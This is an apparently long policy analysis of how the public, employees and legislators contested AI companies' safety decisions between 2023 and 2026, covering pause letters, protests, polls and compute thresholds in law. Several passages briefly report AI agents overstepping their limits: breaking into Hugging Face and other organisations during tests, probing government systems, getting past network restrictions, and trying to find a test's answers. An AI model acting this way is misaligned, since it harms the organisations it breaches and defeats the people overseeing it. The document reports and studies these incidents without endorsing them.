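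Lai argues that users who thought of GPT-4o as a unique companion had no exit, because they believed it could exist only inside OpenAI's service. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives. Still, some users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and others tried to recreate the model for themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The API was only a partial substitute, because on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed version left was from November 2024, before the updates of 2025.

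Keep4o contested more than a product change. About a fifth of the posts with demands asked for more control over which model people used, which challenged OpenAI's sole right to decide. But the campaign remained a dispute between a company and some of its customers. It fell short of backlash because it had not entered mainstream politics. Its vigil drew around 30 people, and it won no visible place in election campaigns or legislation. The responses to the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra and to the suspension of Fable 5 were even further from backlash, because there is little sign of organised public demands about any of these decisions.

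The Grok dispute comes closest to backlash. It entered mainstream politics in several countries, and its critics wanted to reverse a course the company had already taken. It is less clear whether they challenged the usual way such decisions are made. Ofcom and the European Commission used ordinary investigations under existing laws, and the company remained free to launch its next image tool without permission. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were more drastic, but both governments later lifted them. If the critics had also demanded that no company release an image generator without official approval, and politicians had taken up that demand, the case for calling it backlash would be much stronger.

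## How safety thresholds and the pace of development have been contested

Unlike Grok's critics, who could point to pictures anyone could see, people who contest a safety threshold are usually arguing about harm that has not happened yet and a limit the company set for itself. Some want a say in how much danger is acceptable, and others want development to wait until someone outside the companies has checked it. Scientists made the first widely publicised demand of this kind in 2023, and protesters and the companies' own employees have made others since.

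### Two letters that asked companies to stop

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would oversee. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

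No leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments became more interested in the risks, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. The letter probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because ChatGPT's popularity had already caught officials' attention.

Some AI researchers opposed the letter, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who replied that it focused on imaginary future systems and neglected people already being harmed by existing ones. The same objection has recurred in later disputes about the pace of AI.

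The institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

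The 2023 letter would have left the decision to companies, experts and governments. Under the 2025 statement, a company that convinced every scientist would still need public support. The signatories did not explain how to measure that support, and poll answers about pauses and bans vary with the wording of the question. No leading developer accepted the ban. The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 includes a ban, but Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reported that none of the AI bills in Congress was likely to advance soon, with members away before the midterm elections.

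### Protests outside the companies' offices

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models and holds lawful demonstrations. Its most specific complaint was that Google had broken a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to be open about how it tested its models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which came out weeks later. A few dozen PauseAI supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and 60 British parliamentarians then signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

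Few public campaigns have come this close to contesting a safety decision itself. The protesters named a decision-maker, a commitment and a breach, and they got legislators to take up the complaint. But they were asking for a report on a model already in use, a much smaller demand than a halt.

Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The members' trial briefly gave the group a way to demand answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the San Francisco public defender's office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event in November 2025.

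Others protested alone or in pairs. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Two men held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major company did the same.

Trazzi did not get that promise. By July 2026, though, Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, had named Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. That is a weaker commitment, and the strike was at most one of many influences on him. The protests drew press coverage out of proportion to their size, but they stayed small, and none stopped a training run.

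### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the United States government. The number had reached 1,224 by the following day. The signatories argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

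They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not specify the tools, although companies that agreed to a slowdown would presumably need a way to check that their rivals were complying.

Many signatories held senior positions. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

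Signing the letter did not imply much agreement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The AI blogger thezvi, a strong supporter of the letter, praised its drafting in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign without thinking that the time to intervene had come or endorsing any particular view of the danger. This helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes the total a poor measure of how many employees want a slowdown.

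OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Altman said in a podcast that week that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Meta declined to comment.

Pi and colleagues include Google employees' successful protests against Project Maven, a military contract, among their examples of contestation "from below". *Pacing the Frontier* fits that description poorly because its signatories included executives with the power to slow their own companies, yet they addressed their demand to the government. Pi and colleagues also list concession and delay among the tactics institutions use to limit their accountability. Endorsing a request for the government to develop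 tools requires almost nothing of a company, so the companies' warm response is weak evidence that any of them would accept a slowdown.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had already acted on the letter's premise that no company can safely slow down alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards required before the company trained or released a more dangerous model. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful ones, regardless of what competitors were doing.

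Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its goals for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

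Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This argument is serious because a unilateral pause would do little good if another company released an equally dangerous model a month later. Anthropic had also never announced a pause under the old rule.

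Critics replied that a commitment to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had dropped its commitment just as its models were becoming dangerous. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is also easy to avoid, because Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead, and in a close race it could nearly always conclude that it doesn't. Outsiders may learn more from the roadmaps and reports than they did from the old policy, but these documents don't oblige the company to stop.

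Few members of the public seem to have noticed. The change took nothing away from Claude's users, so they had no immediate reason to complain, whereas OpenAI's customers lost GPT-4o overnight. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey had also found, two months earlier, that most people knew little about the AI companies. National pollsters that spring asked about AI in general or about company leaders, not about the pledge. People who closely follow AI policy contested the change, but it never became a popular cause.

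### The public mood in the summer of 2026

The following summer's events were much easier to understand. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and said its models had been trying to find the answers to a test. Anthropic then revealed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Later disclosures involved government systems, including American websites that OpenAI's agents had probed and an Australian portal where an agent had reached files.

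If the public punishes companies for poor safety decisions, opinion should have turned sharply against them. The comparisons over time show little sign of that:

- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had barely changed since March.
- The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share since the question began in March, but only three points more than in August.
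- Semafor reported on 29 July that nearly 40% of adults in a Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

A three-point rise is small for polls of about 1,200 people. If both samples were that size, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The Bentley-Gallup increase is more convincing, but the survey came out about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so most of the interviews probably took place before it. In March, before the public knew about the break-in, Quinnipiac University had already reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI.

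Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presents its September results as a rapid increase in concern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The incidents may well have made that danger more vivid, even if they changed few people's overall view of AI, but the poll has no comparable figure from before the summer.

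In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. More respondents thought a slowdown would be good (55%) than bad (13%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

There is less evidence that the issue weighed heavily with voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, before the incidents. Of those polled, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. In late August, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans to choose the country's most important problem from 14 answers, none of which was AI. Only 7% chose "other", for any reason. Someone worried about losing a job to AI might have chosen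 "economy, unemployment, and jobs", so the poll may understate concern about AI, but AI had hardly displaced the usual concerns.

Voters who did care had no obvious party to turn to. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Only 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. A party would struggle to turn this distrust into votes unless it first persuaded people it would act differently.

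Street protest was modest too. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what the caption calls a "small group" holding signs outside a New York City Council hearing on AI safety in early October.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in September, but the House was in recess until November. Official scrutiny does not necessarily reflect public pressure, since legislators have good reason to demand an explanation when an agent gets into a government's own files, as in Australia, even if their voters have barely noticed.

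### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work that summer. The table lists the main decisions, the internal events that came before them, and what was happening outside the companies.

| Decision | Internal events | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face break-in, and tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Employees' open letter three weeks earlier |
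| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Breaches of three organisations during tests | The same letter, and news coverage of the breaches |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models, including in training (late September) | An agent gets around limits on its internet access | Senate inquiry, and public calls for a slowdown |
| OpenAI cancels the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The same, as well as doubts about OpenAI's share sale |

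Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, drawing on the company's report, attributed it to an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to the summer incidents involving OpenAI's agents and government websites.

Internal tests and incidents are the best-supported cause of these decisions. They came shortly before each decision, the companies cited them, and they match what the companies stopped. For example, OpenAI restricted tool use after an agent got around limits on its internet access. A company that only wanted to calm the public would have had little reason to be so specific. However, these are the companies' own accounts, and giving a technical explanation is less embarrassing than admitting they gave in to critics.

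Employees may have made it easier for the companies to pause. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a letter warning that AI could outrun human control, so he could hardly object when the company paused for two weeks after its agents had broken into another business. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity. But the letter's signatories had asked for government tools, not for their employers to stop training, and neither company attributed its pause to staff pressure.

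OpenAI may have wanted to prevent tougher action by regulators, but no American authority ordered a pause, and Trump opposed slowing down. The effect of private conversations with officials is harder to judge because companies rarely publish them.

There was also a financial motive. Pointer reports that OpenAI postponed its plan to go public that year. A company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to avoid releasing a model that might break into computers, because investors would worry about lawsuits and lost customers. This pressure would come from investors outside the company, not from the general public.

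Public pressure is the weakest of these explanations. Opinion moved little, protests were small, and people could not have demanded the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over test results they had not seen. OpenAI also launched the original GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, during the controversy, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to appease the public. Executives might still have acted because they feared future public anger. Internal messages could show this, as could a pause that followed public criticism but no failed test or incident.

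The pauses also weaken the case Anthropic made in February. Both companies stopped some work without waiting for their competitors, and both remained competitive. But the pauses were short and partial, so they do not show that a company could stop for a year without losing its position.

### Attacks on executives and officials

In April 2026, attackers allegedly targeted Altman's California home twice within days, once with a Molotov cocktail and once with a firearm, according to Newswav. Earlier that month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

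PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home. In late 2025, Stop AI had expelled a co-founder after one of its leaders said the co-founder had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. When the co-founder disappeared days later, Stop AI members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

### Whether insiders' warnings inform the public or serve the companies

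People inside AI companies have unusually good access to evidence about dangerous models, but also much to gain from making those models sound powerful. On one reading, their warnings inform the public. Outsiders would probably know little about agents leaving their test environments if developers did not disclose such incidents, and few people are better placed to judge how soon AI might automate AI research. To thezvi, *Pacing the Frontier* was unmistakable evidence that many employees expected rapid acceleration and were terrified of it, whatever readers thought of the request.

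Luccioni and LaCroix take the opposite view, arguing in their November 2026 paper that the warnings feed a "moral panic" that serves the companies. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of how such panics develop. The media exaggerate a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. In Cohen's classic cases, the group is marginal and has little power to answer back.

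According to Luccioni and LaCroix, AI turns this pattern upside down. The loudest alarms come from the executives, scientists and investors behind the technology, and the threat is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. They argue that companies benefit in several ways:

- a claim that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power, which attracts investment;
- strict licences and compute thresholds can burden smaller competitors more than established companies;
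- talk of unprecedented danger gives industry experts authority over questions that citizens could decide;
- attention to future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission.

The Hugging Face break-in is their best example. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" turned a failure of corporate security into a story about unpredictable machines. This criticism is fair. If a company's employee had broken into another firm's systems during a badly supervised exercise, most people would ask about the supervisor, and existing laws on negligence and computer security would be an obvious place to start.

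The broader argument is weaker. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as involving outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. To show that alarm about frontier models is a moral panic, they would need an independent estimate of how dangerous the models are, and they don't provide one. A warning can also be both profitable and true, as when drug companies profit from warning people about real diseases.

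The companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the marketing explanation. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a lot to lose for publicity. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry. If sceptics also count a cancellation as marketing because it adds to a model's mystique, no decision could count against their theory.

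The insiders' message may still have made people more afraid. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*, a Russian report on a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, says negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. It cites the news site 404 Media's suggestion that regular talk of extinction by people in the industry had influenced Americans. This fits the anxiety in Canada, Britain, Ireland and New Zealand, where people can easily follow American news. But people in the Netherlands and Malta were anxious too, and Gallup's researcher said nobody could yet explain the pattern. Wealth, job security or distrust of technology companies might explain it just as well.

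Americans don't simply repeat what insiders tell them, either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. The behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno told reporters in the spring that most people were far more concerned about their pay and utility bills than about a machine uprising. This suggests the companies have less control over public fears than the moral-panic argument implies, and the warnings have informed people less than those who issued them hoped.

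Companies can also choose what to disclose and which remedies to recommend, so even an honest warning may steer the public towards the rules that companies prefer. The best check is whether they accept limits that would go against their own interests. OpenAI accepted such a limit when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it could reverse that decision at any time. In July, Anthropic supported government tools for slowing the whole industry, five months after it had removed the rule that might have forced it to slow down alone.

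## Compute thresholds in law and the fight over who may regulate

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was voluntary. A company can't change a legal duty so easily, and legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all used training compute to decide which developers have such duties. A developer that exceeds the threshold has to test, publish or report more, but none of these laws limits how much compute it may use, so it can then train a larger model.

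### What crossing a threshold triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to American policy by requiring developers to tell the federal government about training runs above it. State legislators had already borrowed the number when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Law | Compute trigger | Further test | Main duties |
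|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None, but the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
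| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | The same | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | The same | Similar to New York's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The three enacted state laws share a template. California's law counts compute from any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later toward its threshold, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats that definition almost word for word. New York's law exempts companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

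Illinois went furthest. It was the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the version the legislature debated, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, and does not decide whether a model is safe enough to launch. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum first fine is therefore 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

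A training run can easily fall under one law and not another. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. A new model trained with that much compute would use nearly four times the European threshold but fall well short of the American one. If its developer then used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ and California's law would apply. But a developer with revenue of $200 million would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report and reporting incidents.

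Under SB 1047's $100 million cost test, whether the law covered a training run would have depended on chip prices as well as compute. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run just over 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the law would have covered it. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and would not have been covered.

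### Why legislators count computation, and what they miss

California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, meant it to cover very few companies. His office said that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence, and that startups and business customers would have no new obligations. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to favor tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A test of dangerous capability fails the first condition because it requires a trained model.

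The most serious technical objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2024 would take an eighth as much two years later, far below the state thresholds.

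A model can work through a hard question for minutes or hours before it answers, and this extra computation makes it more capable without adding to its training compute. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on the answers of a large one. Some specialised models, such as those that design proteins, may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute that a general chatbot needs. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds to work.

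A fixed compute threshold will also cover more models as computation gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those would be far behind the frontier by then, so the threshold could burden a mediocre model while missing a dangerous one that was trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

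Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have defended compute thresholds, accept much of this but reply that training compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They think regulators should then set safeguards by testing what those models can do. Such a filter can be useful even if it flags some models unnecessarily and misses others it should catch, provided that a better test follows and someone can correct the filter.

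This defence suits the European law better than the American ones. In Europe, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. In California, a dangerous model trained on 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the law regardless of its test results. The legislature noticed this gap, conceding in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's concessions to its opponents included removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The annual review produces recommendations that only new legislation can put into effect.

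### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than any later state law. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would have assessed that risk first, without needing a licence, but the attorney general could have challenged the assessment in court.

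OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle such risks. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill.

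Advocates of open models complained more specifically that the bill would make it legally risky to publish a model's weights, because a company can't control what strangers do with them afterward. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computation on fine-tuning would have become responsible for the result. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over copies that others altered for less, so the advocates were right about the legal risk.

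Among prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun thought it would damage research and open development. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favor, some against their employers' position. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, judged the bill to be the best light-touch one anyone was likely to get.

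In September 2024 the dispute over the bill spread beyond the technology industry. More than 100 actors, directors and other entertainers urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Actors had already contested AI in their 2023 strike, when protection against digital copies of performers was a central demand. Newsom had just signed two laws that gave them such protection.

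Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model.

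The first objection is sound, but it would apply to any compute threshold, including the one Newsom signed into law exactly a year later. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and, after objections in the legislature, independent audits. Legislators also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly committee. Anthropic endorsed the new bill before it passed. By then, Newsom had received a report recommending transparency from experts he appointed after the veto, and its arguments may have persuaded him. Still, the two bills differed much more in their duties, which SB 53 weakened, than in their method of choosing whom to regulate.

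New York repeated the pattern. The legislature's original RAISE Act also barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. They also replaced the original spending tests with California's revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

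### How two polls got opposite answers

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047 three times in the summer of 2024 and found that between 59% and 70% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The table compares the final version of the bill with the Chamber's description and one the institute used.

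| | AI Policy Institute | Chamber of Commerce | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model, or over $10 million fine-tuning one |
| What they have to do | Conduct safety tests | Carry out orders from "state bureaucrats" | Write and follow a safety protocol, test the model, hire an auditor |
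| What they risk | Liability if a model causes catastrophe and they took too little care | Tens of millions of dollars in fines | For a first serious violation, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute |
| Wider effects | None mentioned | Companies and jobs may leave California | Disputed |

The Chamber's question is the worse of the two. Very few small startups spend $100 million on one model, so the state would rarely have had reason to give them orders. The Chamber also told people about a new agency that would determine how companies could develop AI. An earlier draft would have created one, the Frontier Model Division, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final bill had only a board within an existing agency. The fines could have been as large as the Chamber said, though not for a small company.

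The institute described the bill more accurately but mentioned only its attractions. It told respondents about safety tests, but not that the bill might discourage companies from publishing open models or that respected researchers thought it misguided. Most people who answered either question had probably just heard of the bill. The gap of more than 30 points therefore shows how persuasive the two short descriptions were better than it shows support or opposition.

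Other polls from the bill's supporters had similar results. For example, 77% of Californians in a survey for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, favored making companies test for safety risks. The University of Maryland's survey a year later is more helpful, because participants heard both sides and a large majority still favored testing AI programs before use. It covered a different proposal, but it suggests that Californians would have leaned towards SB 1047 after a fair debate. Neither this survey nor the rival polls asked about computation, so none of them can show that Californians wanted the law to start at 10²⁶ FLOP.

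### The attempts to override the states

While states were writing these laws, the technology industry and its allies in Washington tried to block them through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this ban from the bill.

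The opposition was unusually broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators objected in letters to Congress. Child-safety groups also objected because they wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots, as did musicians who feared losing a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise, then abandoned it, saying Congress should not stop states from protecting children and performers until it had passed its own protections.

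A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. A YouGov poll at the time found voters against the plan by about three to one. The poll was for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the plan, and the question was about taking power from the states. Industry pollsters could probably have found a majority for "one national standard" instead of 50 conflicting ones.

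Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration found onerous. An order can't override a state law by itself, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) also records objections from Newsom, civil society groups and Steve Bannon.

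Even so, the pressure may have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

In Congress, supporters of pre-emption had to offer more in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explained the difficulty in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026): "you can't preempt something with nothing". Their later proposals came with rules attached:

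- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, but also to protect children and to prevent AI from raising electricity costs.
- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that in exchange, large developers would face audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.
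- In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill as a national minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By early December, Congress had still not overridden any state's AI law.

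Industry groups argue that companies can't follow dozens of different rulebooks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the saving depends on the group's assumptions. This argument has some force for laws on age checks or automated hiring, where state rules conflict. It is much weaker for frontier safety, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and each law lets developers meet at least its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules.

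### Whether compute was ever the public's issue

The exceptions to pre-emption in the White House's proposals are a good guide to what politicians thought voters cared about. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the March framework would let states keep enforcing general child and consumer protection laws, and would let local authorities decide where data centres go. The administration insisted on pre-empting state regulation of AI model development, which is what compute thresholds govern, and evidently expected less resistance there.

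State laws with broad appeal also tend to address more familiar harms. Republican-led Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Parents can understand that rule without knowing how computation is measured.

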